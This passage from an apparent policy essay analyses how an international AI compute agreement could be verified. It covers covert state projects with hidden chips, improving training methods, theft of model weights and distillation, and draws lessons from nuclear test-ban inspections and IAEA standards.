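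A covert project with 500,000 H100e would need methods 200 times as efficient to match what legal researchers could do with 100 million at the start. At the 1.5-fold yearly rate of improvement used earlier for a world under treaty, such methods would take 13 years to appear. At today's threefold rate, they would take less than five, assuming the gains carry over to smaller clusters. The claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade therefore depends heavily on the agreement slowing the improvement of published methods.

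The AI Futures Project proposes letting legal AI advance mainly through more computing power, while restricting new methods by regulation. It also wants to encourage methods that work only at very large scale, which would be useless to a small covert project. It is uncertain whether regulators could identify such methods in advance. A critic in the discussion expects the rules to slow progress in methods by at most a factor of two, because agencies would be understaffed and companies would skirt the rules. Another critic objects to publishing research and would restrict its spread by law. But the two governments, which are the parties most able to run a covert project, would still know the methods.

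Theft is a more direct threat, because a covert project that stole the parameters of a legal model would skip the training and start at the legal frontier. The calculated 60-fold slowdown would then apply only to further improvements. The same 500,000 H100e could also run a great many copies of the stolen model, which might be dangerous enough without any new training.

Plan A relies on secure data centers to prevent this. According to Alexander, their outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Scher and Thiergart warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. In the scenario, legal developers resume scaling up in January 2030, only months after the agreement. The AI Futures Project says the developers could stay paused for longer if they were not confident in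 their security, but the plan needs the parties to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

A subtler form of theft is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This doesn't require breaking into a data center, since anyone with access to the legal model can collect its answers. The AI Futures Project lists finding better limits on what a covert project could gain this way as an open research problem. Until it is solved, a chip count will be a better guide to the size of the model a covert project could train than to that model's capability.

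### How much doubt an agreement can tolerate

No chip count or search can prove that a covert project doesn't exist. Negotiators faced the same difficulty with nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the doubtful locations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

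The comparison is not encouraging for plans that need thousands of visits a year, although most of those could be domestic inspections. Daley explains that states resist even a few visits because access that reassures the inspecting side can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis. Better analysis doesn't remove this conflict, since the tools that detect violations also let inspectors infer more about everything else they see. Limiting access to protect secrets leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand further inspections.

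In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026), who both work on nuclear policy, advise designers of AI agreements against planning for the worst case. They observe that the fear of a Soviet first strike never really disappeared from American planning. They see politics as a bigger obstacle to strong nuclear verification than technology has been.

Worst-case planning for hidden chips would mean assuming that the other side has 2.8 million H100e, that every published method works on them, that it succeeds in stealing models and that nobody reveals the project. No realistic inspection program could rule out all of this at once. A government that insisted on ruling it out would have to reject the agreement, and its rivals would then have no limits.

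However, there is a good argument for more caution with AI than with nuclear weapons. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, so a small amount of cheating would not have changed the balance. If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI gained a lasting monopoly, one successful covert project could be decisive. Daley's own example is a more modest agreement that only requires the parties to declare large training runs in advance. Failing to detect one undeclared run would do less damage under that agreement, because no party would have stopped its own development on the assumption that the others were keeping to a limit.

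Panda and McKeon also describe a nuclear standard that could help define an acceptable level of doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time for others to respond, not to account for every gram. An AI agreement would need its own definition of a significant quantity, and the proposals imply very different ones. About 160 H100s are enough to break Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, far fewer than any chip count could detect. Under Plan A, where the danger is a covert project that catches up with legal developers, the quantity is probably in the hundreds of thousands of chips, and the verifier would have years to find them.
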